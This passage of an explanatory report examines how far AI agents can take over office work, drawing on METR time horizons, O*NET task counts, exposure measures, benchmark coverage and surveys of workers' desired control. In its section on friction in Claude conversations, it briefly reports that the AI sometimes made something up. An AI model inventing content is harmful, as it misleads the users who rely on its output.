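An agent's horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. METR put the horizon of GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 per cent success but only 25 minutes for 80 per cent (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

These two figures are enough to work out the slope of the curve, since the horizon at any success rate *q* is:

*t_q = t₅₀ / 2^(ln(q / (1 − q)) / β)*

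For GPT-5, *β* is about 0.56, which would put the horizon at about 9 minutes for 90 per cent success and half a minute for 99 per cent. The 99 per cent figure shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't publish one, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found also makes it risky to extend the curve this far. The curve still suggests that the horizon shrinks sharply as the required success rate rises. If a model with a 27-hour horizon had a curve of the same slope, its horizon at 80 per cent would be about five hours.

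How reliable an agent has to be depends on who checks its work. By the break-even rule, the analyst's sales report was worth delegating at any success rate above one in three, because a person would check the result and redo it if needed. A 50 per cent horizon is a reasonable guide for tasks like that, but a poor one for the agent that orders stock for every store overnight.

A success rate of 50 per cent can also combine tasks that an agent reliably completes with tasks it reliably fails. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. When an AI attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if each attempt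 were independent.

This helps an analyst who delegates the same report every quarter. The agent probably either can do the report or can't, and a few careful trials should show which. Someone whose tasks change every week can't learn this way, and has to assume the agent may be unable to do each new task.

### Work that a program can't score

METR's tasks are tidier than most work because each has complete instructions and a program that scores the result. The professionals whose times it measured started each task with little or no background, so METR compares its task lengths to the time a new employee or freelancer would need. An analyst who already knows what each store's notes mean might finish a "27-hour" task much sooner. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it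 with a program.

METR's November tests included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of general capability, met the standard it sets for its employees. The test covered one organisation with a demanding standard, and a draft that falls short of it can still save time. But the result means that a person would have to stay involved, even with the strongest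 public models of late 2026.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam tries to quantify the gap between tests and ordinary work by comparing METR-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80 per cent success, the METR-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough because he estimated the METR figures from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. Dividing OpenAI's ratio by the 2.3 from the robustness check would still leave a 14-fold gap. METR's horizon is better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of how much of the analyst's week they could take over.

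### What machine checking adds

Mathematics shows how much difference an automatic check can make. When a proof is written in Lean, a computer can check every step, and people can divide a long proof into smaller results. Once someone has stated a smaller result precisely, one agent can prove it while others use it. Several agents could together finish a larger proof than any of them could alone, although under METR's definition, work that can be divided among agents isn't one long task.

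Machine checking makes this division of labour safe. In the invented sales report example, splitting the work into pieces didn't reach 80 per cent because an error in any piece spoiled the whole report. A proof checker rejects a faulty piece at once, using almost no human time, so the agent can try again. If each attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time.

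Retrying has limits, though, because attempts at the same task aren't independent. GPT-5 never succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, so six tries at each task and a perfect checker would have raised its completion rate from half to only about two thirds. The remaining third would need a different approach, such as giving the agent a smaller piece of the task or a better plan, and a person might have to find it.

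Checking also helps when models are trained. Epoch AI found that AI progress has sped up in programming and mathematics, and notes that answers in both are easy to verify automatically. This makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that can't be checked this way.

Even in mathematics, a checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. If a definition is subtly wrong, the computer will accept a valid proof of a different theorem, so people still have to read the definitions and the final statement, though this is usually far less reading than the whole proof. For the sales report, the equivalent check covers much less of the work. A program can confirm that the totals match the store files, but it can't determine whether returned goods should count as sales.

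## Which occupations and tasks use computers in ways agents could support?

Agents that work through software can help only with work that people do, or could do, on a computer. One count puts this work at 2,131 of the roughly 19,000 tasks in O*NET, and another at 5,806. Agents can't necessarily do all of these tasks, and agent benchmarks concentrate on one field, computing and mathematics.

### Two counts from one catalogue

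Shao and colleagues made the smaller count to choose tasks for their survey of workers. They began with 18,796 task statements from 923 occupations and kept a task only if it met four conditions:

- The occupation mainly involves using computers.
- A worker can finish the task on a computer.
- O*NET classifies the task as either core or supplementary to the occupation.
- Workers do the task at least monthly.

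This left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. The language model GPT-4o judged the first two conditions. For the first, it received only the occupation's title and the question "Does this job mainly involve using computers?" If it answered no, all of that occupation's tasks were excluded, even those done on a computer. For example, if it answered no for nurses, typing up patient notes wouldn't count, even if nurses do it for every patient.

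The fourth condition excludes a good deal of office work. The analyst's quarterly sales report would fail it, and so would an annual budget or tax return, even though many people would be glad to have help with these long tasks.

The larger count comes from *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, in which Wang and colleagues found 5,806 computer-use tasks in 743 occupations. They had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet label each task as digital or physical, based on the kind of work it primarily requires. They don't explain exactly how they got the count from these labels, but they mention no rule about how often people do a task or whether the occupation mainly uses computers.

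The larger count has 2.7 times as many tasks and 2.6 times as many occupations as the smaller one. Both include between seven and eight tasks per occupation, out of an average of about 20. This suggests the difference between the counts comes mostly from Shao and colleagues' first condition, which removes whole occupations.

The smaller count suits a survey of people who spend their days at a computer. The larger one is a better guide to how much work agents might help with, because a minor computer task in a very common job can add up to a lot of hours. But neither count measures hours, since one O*NET task might take five minutes a month or most of the week.

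Both counts also give each task a single label, although many tasks mix physical and computer work. For example, a building inspector walks around a site and then writes a report. If O*NET describes both activities in one sentence, a model will probably label the whole task physical, and the count will leave out the report, which an agent could help write.

A language model's answers can also be inconsistent when it is given no evidence. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, asked models whether AI could greatly speed up each O*NET task. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 1 changed the answer for more than 20 per cent of tasks when the prompt contained no evidence, but for less than 1.6 per cent when it included news reports, research abstracts and facts about the workplace.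 Whether a task involves a computer is an easier question, so the two counts probably vary less.

### From a task list to a digital share

Wang and colleagues also used their labels to estimate how much of each field's work is digital. They calculated the share of each occupation's tasks that are digital, then averaged the occupations in a field, giving more weight to those that employ more people:

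*digital share of a field = Σ (workers in occupation × digital share of its tasks) / Σ (workers in occupation)*

The result was 88 per cent for management, 71 per cent for architecture and engineering, and 70 per cent for legal work.

For example, a human resources manager might have eight tasks. The first is shortened from O*NET's list, and the others are invented.

| Task | Digital or physical? |
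|---|---|
| Analyse reports to find the causes of personnel problems | Digital |
| Write job advertisements | Digital |
| Correct errors in the payroll system | Digital |
| Prepare the annual staffing budget | Digital |
| Interview applicants | Unclear |
| Settle disputes between employees | Unclear |
| Advise managers on disciplinary cases | Unclear |
| Show new employees around the building | Physical |

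Three of these tasks consist mainly of talking to people, which is neither digital nor physical work in any ordinary sense. But the prompt that Wang and colleagues published requires the model to label every task as one or the other. The occupation's digital share is 50 per cent (four of eight tasks) if the model labels all three physical, and 88 per cent (seven of eight) if it labels them digital.

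The choice also affects the figure for the whole field. Suppose the field has 200,000 of these managers and 100,000 workers in another occupation whose tasks are 20 per cent digital. The field's digital share is then either 40 or 65 per cent, depending only on that choice.

The example was made to illustrate the problem, so its 88 per cent doesn't prove that the real figure for management arose this way. But managers do spend much of their time with other people, and a model that has to choose between two labels may well label a meeting as digital rather than physical work. It is safer to read the 88 per cent as the share of management tasks that aren't mainly physical. The same doubt applies to legal work, which includes hearings and negotiations. The figure for architecture and engineering is easier to believe, because so much of that work produces drawings or calculations.

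### Five skills and 71.9 per cent

Wang and colleagues used the smaller count to choose the five skills they tested in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* They estimate that these skills, which include data analysis and writing, cover 71.9 per cent of daily work activities in the 287 occupations.

The estimate excludes communication and decision-making, which the researchers class as coordinating people rather than producing something. One of their examples of communication is an advertising manager coordinating with the media.

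The 71.9 per cent applies to a list from which Shao and colleagues' conditions had already removed nearly nine tasks in ten, so it can't be read as a share of all office work. If it refers to the 2,131 remaining tasks, it comes to about 1,530, or 8 per cent of the tasks in O*NET. It also counts types of activity, not time. The human resources manager might spend most of the week in conversation even if most of the tasks listed for the job are analysis and writing.

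Some tasks don't fit the division between producing things and coordinating people. The researchers' example of decision-making is "Approve, prepare, monitor, and adjust operational budgets". Approving a budget is a decision, but preparing one is mostly computation, and an agent could do a lot of it. The useful way to divide such a task between a person and an agent is by step, which a single label for the whole task doesn't show.

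The figure describes how widely people use the five skills, but it doesn't show that the study's 16 tasks represent all the work that depends on them. The researchers estimate that, for each skill, their tasks represent occupations with 70.1 to 95.2 per cent of the relevant employment. This uses "represent" loosely. Their examples of design work include architects' scale drawings, but the study's only design tasks were a logo and a web page.

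### What an agent could speed up

A human resources manager could interview applicants by video, but using a computer for the interviews wouldn't make them suitable for an agent. To estimate what AI could do, researchers measure exposure, which usually means whether AI could save a lot of time on a task.

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) introduced a measure that later studies followed. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. A task scored 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if the model would need additional software that could feasibly be built, and 0 otherwise. They based these scores on what ChatGPT could do in early 2023, when it couldn't plan and carry out a long task.

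The researchers found that about 15 per cent of tasks were directly exposed. With additional software, the share rose to 47 per cent according to human raters and 56 per cent according to the model GPT-4. They didn't try to predict whether AI would replace workers or help them.

Human raters and GPT-4 agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. They gave the same answer on direct exposure 80.8 per cent of the time, but would have agreed about 75 per cent of the time by chance because both put only about one task in seven in that class. The correlation between their answers was 0.22. Most of the human raters knew language models well, but not the occupations they were judging. They mainly rated general work activities, which can mislead. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" describes both a casino cashier, who hands over cash in person, and an online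 merchant, who may do everything on a computer.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, updated the measure for current agents. They kept the rule about halving the time, but assumed an agent that can plan, browse the web and use ordinary office software through the worker's own accounts, without special connections to the company's internal systems. Seven models that anyone can download rated every O*NET task, using news reports, research and information about the workplace. To rate a task, each model had to divide it into two to five parts and decide which one takes up most of the time.

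An occupation's exposure is then the average score of its tasks, weighted by time:

*exposure = Σ (share of working time spent on task × task's score)*

Suppose an agent could halve the time that the human resources manager spends on the analysis, the advertisements and the budget, but would need a special connection to do the same for payroll corrections. Those four tasks score 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, and the other four score 0, so the simple average is 0.44. If the manager spends 10 per cent of the week on the analysis and 5 per cent each on the advertisements, the budget and payroll corrections, the exposure weighted by time is only 0.225, although the same job is up to 88 per cent digital by another measure.

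Weighting tasks by their importance matters for real occupations too. Eloundou and colleagues admit that not doing so gave them some curious results, such as a fairly high score for barbers.

### Thirty million workers, or 74 million

The number of exposed workers depends heavily on how much a task counts toward exposure when AI would need extra software to speed it up. The table shows the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations with an exposure above 0.5. Mouchel and colleagues also adjusted their ratings to fit what people use Claude for, and the last column uses those adjusted ratings.

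| Credit for tasks that need extra software | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings | 2026 ratings, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

If tasks that need additional software or vision get no credit, more workers count as exposed under the new ratings than under the 2023 ones, because the new models more often rate AI as able to speed up a task without extra software. If those tasks get full credit, far fewer workers count as exposed under the new ratings, because the new models placed only 12 to 24 per cent of tasks in that class, compared with 41.4 per cent in 2023.

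Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can settle how much credit to give, because that depends on the measure's purpose. This is true of a national index, but a single company can find out whether its payroll system connects to an agent and what connecting it would cost.

The estimated number of workers exposed to AI also depends on the evidence in the prompt, so a single number leaves out a lot. When the researchers removed that evidence, along with the workplace information and the instruction to divide up each task, the unadjusted count at half credit rose from 39.0 million to 69.0 million.

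In the adjusted version, exposure rose most in jobs that involve analysis and documents, and fell most in jobs that depend on being physically present or responding to people in real time. Scores rose from 0.53 to 0.86 for paralegals and from 0.50 to 0.89 for market research analysts, but fell from 0.96 to 0.21 for court reporters and from 0.48 to 0.05 for general paediatricians. Legal work as a whole rose from 0.49 to 0.60.

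The adjusted version also moved exposure towards better-paid workers. Among the highest-paid fifth, 38.4 per cent work in occupations with exposure scores above 0.5, compared with 0.5 per cent of the lowest-paid fifth. Some of this gap arises because Claude's users mostly do knowledge work. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the unadjusted version for describing what AI can do.

### When collaboration lowers the score

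The adjustment uses data from Anthropic, which counts a task only if it appears at least 100 times in its usage records and scored at least 0.5 in the 2023 ratings. A task that GPT-4 judged unexposed in 2023 therefore gets a zero, no matter how often people now use Claude for it. Tasks that meet both conditions get a weight between 0.5 and 1, which is higher if people use Claude to automate the task than if they use it to augment their own work.

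*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) makes a similar adjustment, lowering projected exposure from 70–80 per cent to 40 per cent for 223 tasks that people do with Claude's help much more often than they hand over to Claude.

This makes sense for someone worried about losing a job, because a task that people share with AI may be less likely to disappear. But heavy collaborative use is also direct evidence that agents already support people, so this is misleading for someone who wants to know where agents could help.

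The rule about halving the time also misses smaller savings. In Mouchel and colleagues' data, 1,288 tasks have recorded use of Claude, and their adjusted version rates 304 of them (23.6 per cent) as unexposed. Most of these 304 tasks involve some drafting or record-keeping but consist mainly of other work. If a task takes an hour and an agent saves 15 minutes of writing, the task scores zero, even though a worker who does it every day would save more than an hour a week.

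The digital share therefore probably overstates how much work agents could support, and the exposure score probably understates it. A better measure would be based on the steps within each task, but O*NET doesn't list them.

### Where the benchmarks are

To compare all this work with what developers test, Wang and colleagues collected 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They analysed a sample of 10,288, taking no more than a few hundred from most benchmarks because many tasks were alike. GPT-5 matched each task to the O*NET job families and work activities it involves. Human reviewers checked 90 examples and agreed with GPT-5's matches about nine times in ten.

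The examples are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6 per cent of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4 per cent of the examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7 per cent, and legal work for 0.3 per cent, although all three fields have high digital shares.

The percentages are out of 19,179 examples, more than the sample contains. The researchers probably counted a task once for each field it matched, since 77.1 per cent of tasks matched more than one. If so, the entire sample had fewer than 70 matches to legal work.

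The number of examples is only a rough guide to what developers work on. A company may focus on one benchmark of 200 tasks and ignore another with 10,000, and its private tests aren't counted. Sampling also changes the proportions. For example, the sample includes only 300 of the 16,833 tasks in WorkArena, a benchmark of routine business software. Still, sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

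Wang and colleagues also compare the benchmarks with total pay in each occupation, which they estimate by multiplying the number of workers by their typical salary. Management again stands out, with a large wage bill but few tests. Low-paid work such as personal care has few tests too, so developers don't seem to choose fields by pay alone. The researchers think developers choose convenient tasks, ones that are easy to describe in words and have answers a program can check.

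### Getting information, working with computers

Getting information and working with computers, two of O*NET's 41 work activities, dominate the examples. Wang and colleagues stress that together they represent less than 5 per cent of employment, but the separate figures they give, 3.1 and 2.4 per cent, add up to 5.5 per cent.

The percentages are small because the researchers divided total employment among 41 activities, according to how important each is to each occupation. If all were equally important, each would get 2.4 per cent, so working with computers is about average and getting information is above average. The comparison therefore doesn't show that developers have picked unimportant skills.

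The more serious problem is that few benchmark tasks involve interacting with others, although almost every job does. This is one of O*NET's four main groups of activities, and it includes coordinating, advising and managing people. The gap matters especially for collaboration, because an agent that works with a person has to ask, explain and adjust, and most of these benchmarks don't score those skills.

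Wang and colleagues report that the benchmarks together cover 56.5 per cent of O*NET's fields and 85.4 per cent of its activities. These figures match 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 activities. The appendix doesn't confirm these counts, but the coverage figures for individual benchmarks are consistent with them. Every figure for fields is a multiple of 1/23, and all but three of the figures for activities are multiples of 1/41. The other three are multiples of 1/9, so the researchers may have scored those benchmarks against the nine broader groups into which O*NET sorts the 41 activities.

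If this reading is right, ten job families have no examples, and a single matching task is enough for a whole family to count as covered. Coverage of individual occupations must therefore be much lower.

Many of the tasks are also narrow. Only 8.5 per cent involve more than three fields, and 27.0 per cent need only one activity. Handwritten benchmarks tend to be broader than program-generated ones.

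### Programming as a general tool

Wang and colleagues acknowledge a good reply to the complaint about concentration. People in many fields use software to do their work, so an agent that gets better at programming may get better at everything else a program can do.

Wang and colleagues' earlier study supports this. Agents wrote programs for nearly all their tasks, including designing the logo. Wang and colleagues estimate that 82.5 per cent of occupations require programming skills, although only 12.2 per cent focus on engineering. They conclude that programs can be tools for doing other work as well as the product of the work.

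The researchers don't define what it means for an occupation to require programming. Few bookkeepers or legal secretaries write code, so the figure presumably includes occupations with tasks that a program could do. They also say that 60.3 per cent of programming use lies outside engineering, but subtracting one figure from the other gives 70.3, and both numbers are percentages of occupations, not of programming use. The general point still holds. Cleaning a spreadsheet, matching invoices and merging sales files are all programming tasks for an agent, whatever the user's job.

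The concentration is also hard to judge because it depends on how researchers label tasks. Wang and colleagues' reviewers disagreed about "build a music recommendation system", which belongs to media by subject and to computing by method. Some computing examples may therefore test skills that are useful elsewhere, although the researchers reduced this problem by letting a task count in several fields.

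How much an agent's programming skill helps with other work depends on what makes that work difficult. Suppose a law firm asks an agent to list the renewal dates in 500 contracts. Programming helps a lot, because the agent can write a program to search every file. But it doesn't help the agent judge whether a client should accept a new renewal clause, because that depends on the law, what the client wants and how badly the other side needs the deal.

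Similarly, programming skill would help the human resources manager with personnel data and the budget, and perhaps with payroll, but it would do little to resolve a dispute between two employees or to decide what the personnel data mean for a team whose manager has just left. Even in data analysis, which suits programs well, agents in the earlier study often made mistakes because they misunderstood what the user wanted.

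Another problem with the reply is that building an agent is different from testing it. Training on programming may well be the fastest way to make agents useful to lawyers, because so many programming answers can be checked automatically. But a law firm still needs to see an agent do legal work to judge whether it is good enough. Finding out whether programming skill carries over to other fields also requires tests in those fields, and a few dozen legal examples are too few to show it.

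A test needn't be large to cover many kinds of work. GDPval covers 11 of the 23 job families with 220 professional tasks, while the programming benchmark SWE-bench covers three with 2,294 and the online shopping benchmark WebShop covers two with 12,251. Some newer benchmarks are based on people's jobs. According to the Stanford SALT Lab, JobBench, released in May 2026, uses Shao and colleagues' survey data to test agents on work that professionals want to delegate. ACTION, a research institute, reports that its members at the University of Washington created JobBench. The main difficulty in building such tests is finding people who know a field well enough to write realistic tasks and recognise a good answer.

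## How much control do workers want, and how much do they keep?

Workers would gladly give AI much of their routine work, but they expect to stay involved in much of the rest. People who use a chatbot mostly stay in charge. When they use agents built to work alone, they hand over far more of the work and mainly decide what should be done.

The best evidence of what workers want is a survey by Shao and colleagues, who published the answers as a database called WORKBank. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rated 844 computer tasks from O*NET. Fifty-two AI experts rated the same tasks for what agents could do at the time.

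### Two questions about each task

Each worker began by describing their job aloud, including how they would like to use AI. They then rated only tasks they had done themselves. To make them think before answering, the researchers also asked how much they enjoyed each task and how worried they would be about their job if AI did it.

For the automation rating, workers imagined an AI system that could do the whole task and said how much they wanted it to do the task for them, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

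For the agency rating, they imagined AI helping with the task and said "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to do it well. Their five possible answers correspond to the levels of the Human Agency Scale:

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| H1 | The agent does the whole task alone |
| H2 | The agent does best with a little human input |
| H3 | Person and agent are equal partners, and do better together than either would alone |
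| H4 | The agent can't complete the task without human input |
| H5 | The agent can't function unless a person is involved continuously |

A higher level isn't better. An analyst might choose H1 for merging the store files and H4 for deciding what to tell the manager.

The middle level is harder to interpret than the others. It is the only one described as giving a better result, but the answer workers chose was worded as "moderate" collaboration. Someone who picked it may have meant an equal partnership or just wanted the middle option.

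### What workers would hand over

For 46.1 per cent of tasks, the average automation rating was above 3, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude. Few tasks drew strong feelings, with only 7.11 per cent averaging 4 or more and 6.16 per cent averaging 2 or less.

When workers gave a rating of at least 3, the researchers asked why. The most common reason, chosen in 69.38 per cent of cases, was to free up time for higher-value work. Workers said the task was repetitive in 46.6 per cent of cases and stressful in 25.5 per cent. They were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or thought their job depended on, but both correlations were weak (−0.28 and −0.22).

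Tax preparers gave the highest possible rating, 5.00, to having AI schedule appointments with clients, while ticket agents gave 1.50 to having it trace lost baggage. In arts, design and media, workers were positive about automating just 17.1 per cent of tasks. Several said they wanted help with the tedious parts of a project but not the creative work.

In the spoken interviews, 28.0 per cent of workers expressed fear or other negative feelings about using AI. Of these, 45.0 per cent didn't trust it to be accurate or reliable, 23.0 per cent feared losing their job, and 16.3 per cent thought it lacked human qualities.

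These averages hide a lot of disagreement. Shao and colleagues fitted a model that allows for workers' age, education, attitudes to AI and other characteristics, then divides the remaining variance into differences between tasks and everything else:

*share due to the task = 0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254) = 0.05*

The task itself accounted for only 5 per cent of the variation in ratings. Two analysts who both clean sales files may therefore disagree about automating that work almost as much as two workers rating different tasks.

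This also makes the ranking of individual tasks unreliable. Shao and colleagues collected 7,016 ratings before exclusions, or about eight per task at most. With eight ratings, the variance in a task's average due to who happened to answer is about 0.16 (1.254 divided by 8), more than twice the 0.066 due to differences between tasks. The overall figure of 46.1 per cent is more reliable because it doesn't depend much on any one task. A developer who wants to respect workers' wishes would do better to let each worker decide how much an agent does than to rely on the task's average.

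### The four zones

Shao and colleagues sorted the tasks into four zones by the automation ratings and the experts' ratings of capability. In the table, the shares and the examples' desire ratings come from the survey, but whether agents could do each example is an illustrative guess.

| Zone | Do workers want it automated? | Can agents do it? | Share of tasks (per cent) | Possible example, with desire rating |
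|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation "Green Light" | Yes | Yes | 43.1 | Tax preparers schedule appointments (5.00) |
| Automation "Red Light" | No | Yes | 31.6 | Librarians classify and catalogue books (1.67) |
| R&D Opportunity | Yes | No | 12.7 | Computing researchers prepare and approve budgets (4.17) |
| Low Priority | No | No | 12.6 | Editors assign stories to writers (1.80) |

The two high-desire zones contain 55.8 per cent of tasks, although workers were positive about only 46.1 per cent. The cutoff for high desire must therefore be slightly lower than the cutoff for a positive rating, and workers feel lukewarm about some "Green Light" tasks.

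To see whether developers were building what workers wanted, Shao and colleagues used a language model to match AI companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, to the tasks their products were meant for. Of these matches, 41.0 per cent fell in the two zones where workers' desire is low, which they call a critical mismatch.

But those two zones contain 44.2 per cent of all tasks. Companies that ignored workers' wishes would land there about that often, so the figure suggests indifference more than a preference for unwanted automation. The researchers also found no significant difference between the zones in the number of companies per task. Academic papers on agents leaned towards the R&D Opportunity Zone, but mostly towards its computing tasks.

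Another comparison suggests that usage data are a poor guide to what workers want. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website, in December 2024 and January 2025. An even spread across the 104 occupations would have given them nearly 10 per cent. But the comparison doesn't adjust for the size of each occupation, and a small occupation would account for little use even if its workers were keen on automation.

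### What a task needs and what a worker wants

H3 was the most common agency level in 47 of the 104 occupations, or 45.2 per cent. Only editors mostly chose H5. Workers chose a higher level than the experts on 47.5 per cent of tasks, and Shao and colleagues report a two-level gap on 16.4 per cent. Workers and experts agreed on 26.9 per cent. On the remaining tasks, about a quarter, the experts thought people should be more involved than the workers did.

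The researchers describe these answers as the level of agency workers desire, but they asked workers how much collaboration the task would need. An analyst who wants to stop cleaning files might still answer H4 because they don't trust an agent to notice that one store reports in another currency. Lack of trust was the most common worry in the interviews, so some of the answers are probably judgements about reliability. If so, the ratings could fall as agents improve, even if workers' wishes stay the same.

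The experts' ratings are also uncertain. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of rater agreement similar to Cohen's kappa, was 0.539 for capability and 0.511 for agency, both below the 0.667 that Krippendorff recommended as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. At least two experts rated each task, with further reviews when ratings were far apart, but many tasks near the edge of a zone could easily belong in the next one.

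Age is a bigger problem for the capability ratings, because the experts were judging the agents of early 2025 and the time horizons METR measures have grown many times longer since then. The experts also judged that most of mathematicians' tasks needed continuous human involvement, a view that is hard to defend now that agents can prove results in Lean.

As agents improve, tasks in the R&D Opportunity Zone will move into the "Green Light" Zone, and Low Priority tasks will move into the "Red Light" Zone. If agents could do all 844 tasks and workers' wishes didn't change, workers would prefer that agents not do 44.2 per cent of them. Disagreements over control would then matter more than they did in 2025, when workers often kept control because agents failed.

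### A quarter of a million conversations

People's survey answers may differ from what they do. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the Human Agency Scale to 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. To protect users' privacy, an Anthropic tool called Clio labelled the conversations and gave the researchers only totals for groups of similar ones. The sample covers ordinary chat, not Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

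A language model classified each conversation as H1 to H5 or "not applicable". It put 72 per cent at H4 and 18.2 per cent at H1 or H2. Less than 10 per cent were at H3 or H5, so the equal partnership that many workers chose in the survey was rare.

Part of the reason is how the researchers defined H4. They labelled it "human leads, AI assists", but the definition they gave the model was that the AI needs human input to complete the task. Almost any chat fits that definition, because a chatbot does nothing until the user writes something. An analyst who pastes in figures and asks for a chart has given input without doing much leading. The 72 per cent is therefore better evidence that people stay involved in chats than that they insist on being in charge.

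The researchers also checked the labels only lightly. For each label, they compared the model's choices with their own on ten conversations from a public dataset. The model was right 56 per cent of the time at first, and they rewrote the instructions until it got all ten right. Even without this tuning, a model that is right 75 per cent of the time would get all ten right about once in 18 attempts.

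The differences between tasks are more convincing, since the same model labelled them all. People left the work mostly to the AI (H1 or H2) in 58.7 per cent of conversations about making slides, 53.3 per cent about converting document formats, and 42.9 per cent about creating spreadsheets. The share was 4.9 per cent for personal medical guidance and 4.2 per cent for fixing household electronics and other hardware. Even so, nearly every kind of task included conversations at all levels, which fits the survey's finding that people disagree about the same task.

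### Control when the stakes are high

Shao and colleagues also rated the stakes of each of these conversations by how hard the result would be to undo, who would see it, and how much harm a mistake could do. The lowest of the four tiers covers private work that is easy to undo, such as personal notes, and the highest covers work such as contracts and regulatory filings.

About a third of conversations had no task with clear stakes. Of the rest, 56 per cent were in the top two tiers, or about 37 per cent of all conversations. In legal and financial guidance, 24 per cent were in the highest tier.

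People put more work into conversations when more was at stake. The average length rose from 6.5 turns in the lowest-stakes tier to 12.4 in the highest, and requests became more specific. The share of conversations in which people used the output unchanged fell from 21 to 13 per cent. The researchers point out that in some of that 13 per cent, people may have edited the output later in another program.

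The share of people who substantially reworked the output rose from 46 per cent in the lowest tier to 60 per cent in the second highest, then fell to 52 per cent in the highest. More people in the highest tier instead asked the AI to explain its answer, a share that rose from 11 to 21 per cent.

The researchers say this could mean that people are examining the output more closely before they rely on it, or that human oversight is getting weaker where it matters most. It is hard to tell from the transcripts which is happening. Someone who asks what a contract clause means may be checking the draft, or may be unable to judge it and about to sign it anyway.

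### Where collaboration broke down

Almost half of the conversations (49.7 per cent) contained friction, which the researchers define as anything that slowed the user's progress. The user alone caused 19.4 per cent of these cases, nearly always by giving too little detail. The AI alone caused 38.6 per cent, mostly because it couldn't do what the user wanted, and sometimes because it made something up. In the remaining 42.0 per cent, the user's request was vague and the AI misread it.

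Users tried to fix the problem themselves in 78.7 per cent of cases. Conversations ended productively 81.5 per cent of the time when users challenged the AI's reasoning, and 76.8 per cent of the time when they corrected a factual error. Rewording a request without changing its substance was less successful.

Arguing with the AI may not get everyone the same results. To challenge its reasoning or correct its facts, a user has to know enough to see what is wrong, and people with that knowledge might have succeeded by other means. The figures also contain little information about people who gave up. Still, they show that control takes effort and knowledge as well as permission, much as Bainbridge found with plant operators.

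### Anthropic's two categories

Anthropic has been tracking how people use Claude since 2025 in a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index. A language model sorts each conversation into one of five patterns, which the company groups into automation and augmentation:

- **Automation** covers *directive* conversations, in which the user sets a task and Claude completes it with little discussion, and *feedback loops*, such as asking for an edited email and then for a more casual version.
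- **Augmentation** covers *task iteration*, in which user and Claude refine the work together, *validation*, in which Claude gives feedback on the user's work, and *learning*, in which it explains something.

The difference between a feedback loop and task iteration separates the two categories, but it is small. If the analyst asks for a summary of the quarter's sales and then for a shorter one, the exchange could count as either.

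The table shows the percentage of Claude.ai chat conversations in each category. The percentages don't add up to 100 because some conversations fit neither category.

| Date of the data | Augmentation | Automation | Directive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56 | 41 | 27 |
| August 2025 | 47 | 49 | 39 |
| November 2025 | 52 | 45 | 32 |
| February 2026 | 53 | – | – |

The 2025 figures come from the January 2026 Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026), which gives the changes from August to November but not the August totals. The February figure comes from the trade publication PPC Land. Chat use has stayed close to an even split between automation and collaboration, with no steady move towards automation. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory of earlier conversations, may have encouraged more collaboration in late 2025.

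Companies can also build Claude into their own software through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, often with nobody reading each reply. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77 per cent of business use through the API as automation, compared with about half of chats.

That share fell sharply by February 2026, according to the March report from Anthropic (2026). The fall may reflect a change in what Anthropic was counting rather than companies putting people back in charge. By February, Claude Code made up a large part of the API data, and it splits one programming job into many small requests that Anthropic labels separately.

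### Thirteen exchanges or one prompt

The text of Anthropic's newest Economic Index report (June 2026) gives no new overall split. Anthropic explains that chat transcripts no longer capture how people use AI, because sessions increasingly consist of long tasks done by agents. It instead rates how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme).

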